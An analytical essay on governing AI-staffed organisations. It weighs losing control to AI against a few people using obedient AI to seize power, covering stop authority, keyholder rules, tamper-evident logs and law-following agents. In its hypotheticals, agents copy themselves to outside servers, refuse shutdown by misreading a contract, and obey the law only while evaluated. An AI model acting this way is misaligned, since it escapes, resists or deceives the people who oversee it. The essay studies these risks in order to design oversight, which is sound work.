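*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish that catastrophe will follow, because societies have ways of correcting abuses, and anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain why those would fail. Davidson and colleagues argue that these corrections also depend on people. A court order against a president achieves little if the police are AI agents that obey the president. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that voters and leaders can each restrain the other, leaders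 for instance by restricting speech, and that leaders are better placed to use AI to do so.

### Two failures with opposite remedies

Humans could lose control to AI, either suddenly or through the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A few humans could also use AI that does exactly what they want to gain too much control. Measures to prevent one of these failures can make the other more likely.

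Suppose an AI company with 50,000 agents adopts a rule that only the chief executive may approve their important actions or stop them. One night some of the agents start copying themselves to outside servers. The rule works well in this case because the chief executive stops them within a minute, without having to assemble a committee or settle who is in charge.

A month later she tells the agents to search for compromising material on the senators who are drafting an AI law. An engineer notices, but he has no power to stop the agents, and neither do the head of security or the board. Under the same rule, only her own conscience can now restrain her, whereas before the company had agents she would have needed investigators, any of whom might have refused or called a journalist.

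| Measure | Effect on the risk of losing control to AI | Effect on the risk that a few people gain too much control |
|---|---|---|
| Give one person sole power to approve and stop | Lower, because she can act quickly | Higher |
| Make agents more obedient | Lower | Higher, if few people command them |
| Let agents refuse orders | Higher, if they refuse wrongly | Lower |
| Give more groups access to powerful AI | Higher, because there are more agents to watch | Lower |

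The two failures can also happen together. A leader who replaces human staff to seize power also removes the people who might have noticed the AI misbehaving.

Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), a proposed ballot initiative numbered 25-0034, lists loss of human control and concentration of power as separate harms that leading AI companies would have to prevent or mitigate. A new state commission could issue an immediate order over an imminent loss of human control, but not over concentration of power alone. An attack on vote counting would probably qualify as a catastrophic harm, while a company that slowly gathered political influence would not.

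### Do formal checks hold?

Many founders keep control of their companies through super-voting shares. If these shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, a founder who owns a fraction f of the company, all in super-voting shares, has 10f / (10f + 1 − f) of the votes, a majority once f passes 1/11, or about 9%. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta and has about 60% of the votes, enough to replace the directors on its board.

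Controlling a company's shareholder votes does not always keep a person in charge. Adam Neumann controlled the votes at the office-rental company WeWork, yet he resigned as chief executive in September 2019 after investors balked at its planned stock market listing. WeWork was running out of cash, and the investors could refuse to supply more.

By contrast, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI could not enforce its decision to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the formal authority to dismiss him, and said he had not been consistently candid with it. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required his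 removal.

The employees prevailed because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI agents had been doing most of the research, the threat to leave would have been much weaker, and the outcome would have depended on who controlled the agents. If the board had held the passwords to the agents, it could probably have dismissed Altman for good. Altman could have used those passwords to lock the board out. A board that wants real authority over an AI-staffed company therefore needs its own technical means of stopping the agents.

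U.S. policy currently relies heavily on AI companies' own boards. On September 29, 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to those boards and assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

### Separate powers to start and to stop

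An organization can reduce both risks by making dangerous actions hard to start and easy to stop. Suppose five people hold keys to the agents. Each has a 10% chance of going along with an abusive order, and a 70% chance of noticing a runaway agent and reaching the controls within an hour. If they act independently, the results are:

| Rule | Chance that an abusive order gets approval | Chance that someone stops a runaway agent within an hour |
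|---|---|---|
| One person approves and stops | 10% | 70% |
| Three of five must agree to approve or to stop | 0.9% | 84% |
| Three of five must agree to approve; any one can stop | 0.9% | 99.8% |

Letting any one keyholder stop the agents makes needless stops more likely. If each keyholder has a 2% chance of stopping them needlessly in a given month, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%. A keyholder could also use this power as leverage. If AI agents pay a country's pensions, for example, someone who can halt the payments can demand something in return for letting them continue. To limit these risks, one person's stop could lapse after two days unless two others confirm it. Oldham sets a similar limit on the commission's emergency orders. They would expire within 14 days unless the commission held a hearing, after which it could extend them for up to 60 days.

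The figures in the table also depend on the keyholders being independent, as four-eyes controls do. If the chief executive chooses all five, they may well approve whatever she wants. Under the California initiative, the governor would appoint three of the seven commissioners, the attorney general two, and the two houses of the legislature one each. The governor's appointees would be one short of a majority, and no official could remove a commissioner without cause. But the appointing bodies may still share interests. Democrats held the governorship, the attorney general's office and both houses from 2011 through 2025.

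The initiative also limits the commission's power. The commission could delay a company's expansion only if a competitor had shown that better protections were feasible, and it could never use such delays to hold back the whole industry. These limits would make it harder for the commission to control AI development, but they would also leave it few ways, outside an emergency, to address a weakness that every company shared.

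A public log would show outsiders who had used these powers. Some orders have to stay secret for a while, but the organization can still publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. A court or inspector who later reads the full log can check it against the fingerprint to detect tampering. The fingerprint cannot reveal an order that nobody recorded, so the agents should accept only instructions that come through the log. The log should also cover changes to the agents' training and standing instructions, because someone could use those to plant a hidden loyalty.

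### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building AI agents that serve whoever they work for but will themselves refuse to break the law. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that helps its boss and it expects to get away with it.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes an insolent prisoner by forging a doctor's note to withhold medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state usually pays the damages. If an AI agent did the same thing while running the prison, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a legal person, and the state might be immune. They therefore want governments to test whether agents follow core constitutional and criminal law before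 giving them sensitive jobs.

The law has some advantages over a company's own list of values as a limit on what AI agents do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) points out that elected legislatures make much of the law, its sources are public, and courts settle disputes about its meaning.

The main difficulty is that an agent able to refuse has taken back some of the authority humans were supposed to keep. For example, an agent might wrongly conclude that shutting it down would breach a customer's contract, and refuse to stop. A sensible limit is to let agents decline to act but never resist being stopped. Even then, somebody has to decide what the law means. An agent that relied on its own reading might reach conclusions no court would accept, while one that predicted how a court would rule would have little guidance on the many government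 decisions that never reach court. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether agents that reject the president's reading of the law would intrude on the president's power to interpret it for the executive branch.

Human soldiers who refuse orders also take back some authority, but each of them judges separately. Ten thousand copies of one model are likely to reach the same conclusion, so a single mistake could paralyse a ministry if they refuse a lawful order, or let a crime through everywhere if they accept an unlawful one. Anyone who can change how all the copies interpret the law gains great power. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge could redirect every law-following agent in the country, and suggest sending disputes first to a randomly chosen panel of judges.

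Participants at the 2025 workshop raised the problem that AI agents could obey the law too strictly. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and agents that never make exceptions could strictly apply rules that legislators did not expect anyone to apply that way. This is a good reason to require obedience only to serious laws.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can build agents that keep following the law, because an agent might obey it under evaluation and break it once oversight weakens. A ruler can also change the law. In March 1933 Germany's parliament passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws without parliamentary approval, and an agent that followed the new statutes would have served him.

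Law-following agents are a better defence against a sudden illegal order than against a leader who has already captured the legislature and courts. If the agents refuse a lawful order by mistake, a government can still give the job to human staff, provided it has kept enough of them.
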